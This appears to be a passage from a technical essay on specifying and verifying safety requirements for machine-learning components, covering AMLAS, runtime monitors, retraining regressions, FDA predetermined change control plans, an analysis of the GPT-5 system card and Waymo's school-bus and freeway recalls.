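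One of its diagnoses looks wrong. The paper attributes the larger network's late braking to longer processing time, which rose from 5.6 to 7.2 milliseconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in the extra time, so the late braking probably has another cause. If the new limit on processing time rests on this diagnosis, it could be as irrelevant as a requirement guessed before training, and could rule out better networks for no benefit.

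### Which limits may change

The case for fixing thresholds early is that a test provides evidence only if the model could have failed it. A team that sees a score of 94% and then sets the limit at 93% learns nothing about safety from the pass. The York group's relaxed accuracy threshold for lane detection shows how tempting it is to set limits after seeing the results.

Thresholds set before training may be impossible for any model to meet, or may use a measure that does not suit the task. For example, SMIRK's developers could not have used an ordinary false positive rate, because it requires a count of true negatives. An object detector has no such count, since any patch of background could be a true negative. The developers limited false positives per image instead.

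Much of the disagreement disappears if engineers separate limits on harm from limits that divide the work among components. Suppose a car may overlook a pedestrian in at most one encounter in 10,000 (all the figures are invented). The engineers plan for a camera model that misses one person in 100 and a radar that misses one in 100 of the people the camera misses. After training, the camera model misses one in 50. The engineers can collect more data, improve the radar until it misses only one in 200 of the people the camera misses, or restrict the car to conditions where the camera does better. They have no grounds to relax the limit of one in 10,000, because the model's performance doesn't change how many deaths people are willing to accept.

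Three safeguards keep such changes from becoming circular. The first is to record a justification that would hold even if nobody knew the model's score. For example, a team could justify a change by saying that the radar detects 199 of every 200 people the camera misses, if tests support this, but not by saying that this was the best model it had. SMIRK's team recorded each correction it made after its inspections as a separate change in a public repository, so outsiders can look for the reasons.

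Another safeguard is to use fresh test data whenever a test result has led the team to change the model or the limit. The team should also decide in advance how many attempts it may make, because each one is another chance to pass by luck. The earlier test requires 300 encounters without a late detection, and a model exactly at the 1% limit passes it about 5% of the time. If the team may test five such models, each on new data, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. Requiring 459 encounters instead lowers that chance to about 5%.

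The last safeguard is renewed approval by the people responsible for the hazard analysis. In SMIRK's inspections, the reviewers who had raised a problem checked that it was solved. A reviewer making the same check on the later decision to switch off the anomaly detector within 10 metres would have asked what prevents ghost braking there. Test results on a component also have to go back to the system's designers, as Lewis and colleagues propose, especially when the designers have asked for something unrealistic.

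### Models trained before the requirements existed

Many teams start from a model that someone else has trained. The REAL researchers used an existing network, while SMIRK's developers trained theirs from scratch. Lewis and colleagues argue that an already trained model still has requirements derived from the system, even when a team designs the whole system around it. The team then sets the requirements after the model has been trained but before deciding whether to accept it.

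Requirements on the model's performance work in much the same way as before, but requirements on its training data work differently because the buyer cannot change data that somebody has already collected. The buyer can inspect the data if the supplier allows it, but the supplier may refuse. One of Heyn's interviewees said that a model was a black box only because the supplier would not reveal the details. The buyer can also add data, as the REAL researchers did with children. For the final test, the buyer should collect new examples, since the model may already have been trained on any that are public.

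Large language models are an extreme case, because their developers train them for almost any use. The main public evidence about their safety is the system card, a document in which the developer describes a model's abilities, risks and tests. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, examines the card of about 60 pages that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025. Two annotators collected the card's claims about what the model can do and which threats OpenAI had reduced, inferred the requirement behind each claim, and settled the results with a third expert. They found 74 claims and 22 implicit requirements.

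The evidence is very uneven. Twenty-nine claims support the requirement that GPT-5 have little or no ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, though half of this evidence concerns safeguards rather than the model's own abilities. Only one claim, consisting of results on a single benchmark, supports the requirement that GPT-5 "shall be fair", and the card does not define fairness.

The study can show which public claims lack support, but not what OpenAI required before training, because the researchers worked backwards from the claims. They inferred, for example, that GPT-5 must maximise its ability to improve itself within a defined scope. OpenAI's framework tracks self-improvement as a risk, so the company is unlikely to have set this as a safety requirement. OpenAI may also have internal requirements and tests that the card omits. Khuu and colleagues accept that they would need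 to interview the card's writers to check their list, and that their results do not extend to other cards.

Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models; for example, it must make false statements less often than they do. A developer can easily set such a target before training because it already has the older model's score. But meeting the target does not show that the new rate is low enough for any particular use. A hospital that wanted GPT-5 to sort emergency patients would still have to decide how many urgent cases the model may overlook, then test it on patient records it has never seen.

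## Keeping requirements satisfied after deployment and retraining

An acceptance test covers one version of a model, usually running on stored data. The model then goes into a car or a hospital system, where other parts supply its inputs and act on its outputs. Its developers will probably replace it eventually. AMLAS addresses both deployment and replacement in its sixth and last stage, which engineers must repeat every time they update the component.

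### AMLAS stage 6

Engineers start by connecting the model to the real sensors and to the software that uses its outputs. They predict errors in the model's inputs and outputs and record them in an "erroneous behaviour log". Earlier tests show which wrong outputs to expect. Wrong inputs can come from sensor noise, unusual surroundings or someone deliberately trying to cause an error. The rest of the system has to stay acceptably safe despite these errors. For example, because people don't suddenly disappear, the system can assume a pedestrian is still there when the model loses them for a few frames.

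The engineers then run the whole system through operational scenarios, such as changing lanes or stopping at a red light, and compare its behaviour with the system safety requirements. They can use simulation, real hardware with simulated inputs, a test track or a "shadow deployment", in which the new system processes live inputs while an established one stays in control. AMLAS warns that simulators often poorly reproduce sensor noise, such as reflections in lidar data. Shadow deployment includes real noise, but the new system never controls the car, so the test can't show how its decisions would change its later inputs.

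These tests are necessary because a model can meet all its requirements inside a system that fails. ML-12, for example, is the invented requirement to detect a pedestrian within five frames of the moment they are 25 metres away. In the calculation behind it, the car needs 23.5 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 1.5 metres. A test on stored images would not count the time the installed camera takes to capture and transmit each one. If that takes 0.15 seconds, the car travels another 1.7 metres and reaches the pedestrian before it stops, although the model passed its test. Similarly, if a bump turns the camera by one degree, the car will misplace a pedestrian 25 metres away by 44 centimetres, even if the model draws a perfect box around them in the image.

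In the stage 6 argument, engineers claim that the component meets its allocated requirements once installed and will keep meeting them in operation. To support the claim about operation, they must show that the design tolerates the predicted errors and that the system's observed behaviour stays acceptable. AMLAS explains the design part in some detail but leaves the evidence from observed behaviour to other guidance. This gap is significant because engineers may discover unpredicted errors only in operation.

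### Requirements on a runtime monitor

A runtime monitor checks the component during operation and triggers a safer response when something seems wrong. AMLAS calls for monitoring the model's inputs, outputs and internal states, as well as the assumptions engineers made about the system and its environment. Each kind of monitor misses different problems. The requirements in the table are invented.

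| What the monitor checks | Example of a requirement | Errors it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the domain | Raise an alarm within 0.5 seconds when daylight falls below a set level | Misses in ordinary daylight |
| The model's uncertainty | Raise an alarm when confidence in an object stays between 30% and 70% for five frames | Confident mistakes |
| Implausible outputs | Raise an alarm when a tracked pedestrian disappears in open view | Pedestrians the model never detects |

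The requirement also has to allow enough time to reach a safe state. In an AMLAS example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight must hand control to the driver when the light drops below a set level. If the driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres in that time. At dusk the light fades slowly, so engineers can set the handover level well above the level at which the detector starts to fail. At a tunnel entrance the light drops within a second, so the car needs either a map that warns of the tunnel in advance or a detector that works in the dark for at least ten seconds. With the second option, the detector's operational design domain (ODD) has to be wider than the car's.

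A monitor takes a share of the risk allowed for the system, so it needs its own limits on missed alarms and late responses. When the model misses a pedestrian, the car fails to respond if the monitor raises no alarm, or if it raises one too late for the backup to work:

P(car fails) = P(model misses) × [P(no alarm) + P(alarm) × P(response too late)]

The probabilities in the brackets apply to encounters in which the model has missed a pedestrian. Suppose the car may fail in at most 2 of 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian (the figures here are invented). The engineers allow the model to miss one pedestrian in 1,000, the monitor to overlook 1% of those misses, and the backup to respond too late to 1% of the alarms. The car would then fail in just under 2 of 100,000 encounters, so the allocation meets the limit in theory.

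The monitor looks for unexplained moving objects in the same camera images. To test it, the engineers delete the model's detections from randomly chosen encounters and count how often the monitor fails to notice. It fails in 1% of them, exactly as allowed. But low sun affects the model and the monitor alike:

| Light | Share of encounters | Model misses | Monitor fails to notice a miss | Both fail |
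|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.00025% |
| Glare from low sun | 1% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| All encounters | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.025% |

The model and the monitor each meet their own limit, but they fail together in 25 of 100,000 encounters, whereas independent failures would coincide in only one. This happens even though the correlation between their failures is only about 0.08. Late responses bring the car's total to 26 failures per 100,000 encounters, 13 times the limit. The test with deleted detections did not reveal the problem because it spread the misses evenly over all encounters, while half of the model's real misses occur in glare.

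One solution is to keep the car out of glare. A program can calculate the sun's position from the time, place and direction of travel, without another trained model. This rule would have to exclude 97% of encounters with glare to bring the monitor back within its share. Another solution is a monitor that uses radar, which sunlight does not affect.

Engineers should therefore test a monitor on the model's real misses. To show with 95% confidence that it overlooks at most 1% of them, they need to see it catch about 300 misses without overlooking any. If the model misses once per 1,000 encounters, that takes about 300,000 encounters, the same number needed to show directly that the model and monitor fail together in at most one encounter in 100,000. Adding a monitor can make a system safer, but doesn't by itself reduce the testing needed to prove it. Engineers can reduce testing by deliberately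 looking for hard cases, if they can also estimate how often each kind occurs in service.

False alarms need a limit too. If the monitor raises an alarm in 1% of the encounters in which the model is right, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Each false alarm could stop a car in traffic, which is itself a hazard. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but would leave less time for a safe response.

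Limits on false alarms, like limits on misses, should apply separately to each group of people and each set of conditions. SMIRK's safety cage, for example, wrongly rejected the road worker far more often than the other two pedestrians. The requirement must also specify how the system responds to an alarm. SMIRK ignored every object the cage rejected, which prevents needless braking but is the worst response if the object is a person.

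### Which links a change can break

After a change, engineers have to work out which parts of the safety case still hold. Provenance records show which version each test result belongs to, but not whether the result still applies.

| What changes | What to re-examine |
|---|---|
| Training data or labelling rules | Data requirements, coverage of the ODD, and the tests of every model trained on the new data |
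| Weights | All tests of the model's requirements, the monitor's thresholds, and the overlap between the model's misses and the monitor's |
| Camera or computer | Match between the training images and the new camera, response time, and whether the converted model still behaves like the trained one |
| Operating area | Hazards, scenarios, assumptions about the environment, and coverage of the data, even if the model stays the same |
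| Another component | Assumptions behind the allocation, and the system-level scenarios |

Retraining affects the most test results because one set of weights handles every condition. Training that improves the model's answers in dry weather can make them worse in rain. In the next table, the model must miss no more than 5% of pedestrians in each kind of weather (again, the numbers are invented).

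| Weather | Encounters | Missed before retraining | Missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,000 | 360 (4%) | 180 (2%) |
| Rain | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 80 (8%) |
| All | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 260 (2.6%) |

The new model misses a third fewer people overall but violates the requirement for rain, which the old model met. This can easily happen if most of the added training images show dry roads. A small test set might not reveal the violation. With 50 encounters in rain, engineers would expect the misses to rise from two to four, a difference that could well be due to chance.

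A retrained model can also make the system less safe even if the model itself improves in every kind of weather. Suppose the old model missed ten people in a test and the monitor caught nine of those misses. The new model misses only five, but they are harder cases and the monitor catches two. The car now overlooks three people instead of one. Engineers who tested the new model without the monitor would see only the improvement and approve it.

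Every update also needs fresh test data, so a company that retrains every month has to keep collecting and labelling images, including enough that show the rare conditions. The initial plan should include the cost of this work.

### FDA plans for future versions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers settle many of these questions before the first version goes on sale. Normally, a manufacturer must resubmit a device for review before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes along with the original device, and the manufacturer can later make those changes without another submission.

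The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued on 18 August 2025 according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). It keeps the three parts of the earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is the source of the details below. The example in the table is invented.

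| Part of the plan | Content | Example: software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it should achieve | Retrain on new X-rays to raise recall from 92% to at least 94% |
| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, evaluating and updating, with acceptance criteria | Test on 2,000 unseen X-rays; recall of at least 94%, with no more false alarms than before |
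| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | Faster treatment, but possibly worse results for children if the new X-rays show mostly adults |

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Suitable changes include retraining on more data from the same kind of patient, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the original patients. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will consider plans in which the software updates automatically, whereas EASA does not yet accept learning in service.

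To verify an update, the manufacturer compares it with both the original device and the latest modified version. Comparing it with the original prevents a gradual decline in performance. If each update were only compared with the version before it and could lower recall by up to one percentage point, five passing updates could reduce recall from 95% to 90%. Comparing it with the latest version prevents the update from undoing earlier improvements. The manufacturer must also check that the update still meets the specifications it was not meant to change. The retrained pedestrian model would have failed this check.

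If an update misses its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the plan should require the manufacturer to record the failure and withhold the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an analysis finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, which is reasonable if, for example, a file was corrupted. The FDA sets no limit on the number of attempts, but it asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about that data.

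The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which can lead to seizure or an injunction. Developers therefore can't relax a threshold after a disappointing score without going back to the regulator, so the requirements on future versions are fixed more firmly than under most methods described so far.

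The plan doesn't guarantee that the threshold was right. The FDA recommends a traceability table that links each change to the methods for making and testing it. Like other matrices, the table shows where to find a method but not why a recall of 94% is enough. The agency does ask which clinical considerations led to the acceptance criteria, and the answer could serve as a satisfaction argument. Other countries may adopt similar plans, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for them, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports.

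### Waymo and the stopped school buses

NHTSA does not approve driving software before its release, so it can first learn of faults in an update after the software is on the road. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after a media report about one of its cars passing a school bus. According to NHTSA, the driverless car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side, past students who were getting off. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off.

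NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted in December, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's cars had long had a function that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. The fault appeared only when the new release changed the function's input, the software's predictions of what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the function made the car drive on.

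Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, by monitoring its fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October, a safety committee decided on 30 October to release a fix early, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November. By then, police had issued 12 citations and no collisions had occurred. The fix stops the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying still for a school bus.

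In this recall, evidence from the field changed a requirement, because the remedy settled a conflict between two rules for the whole car. A rule that the car must stay still for the bus, whatever it predicts about other vehicles, also protects children when a prediction is wrong, provided the car recognises the bus and its signals. The case does not prove what retraining can do, because the recall report does not state whether the prediction method was a learned model, and its field for the cause is blank.

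Ordinary test driving would have been a slow way to find the fault. Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so the 12 citations work out to about one per 1.2 million miles. There were more incidents than citations, but a scenario test with a stopped bus, repeated for every release, would still have been far quicker. The test would have had to include whatever traffic led the software to classify the car as in the way.

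The incidents continued after the November fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car violated the same system requirement as before, but this time because a human check failed. A test of the fix could not have caught this failure, because the fix dealt with the software's priorities.

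Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the fix was adequate, since most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Most incidents could fall in that period even if their rate had dropped, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the period after the fix may be much longer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that the total count is not public and that Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March.

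A similar problem on freeways led Waymo to change the operating conditions as well as the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six times in April 2026 when cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. These possible failures need different requirements, because better recognition would not stop a car that recognises the zone and enters it anyway. The June update addressed both and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

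*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, but its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways throughout the country. The November recall covers all 4,488 vehicles. The remedy for now is to keep them off freeways, which works whether or not the software can recognise a closed lane.
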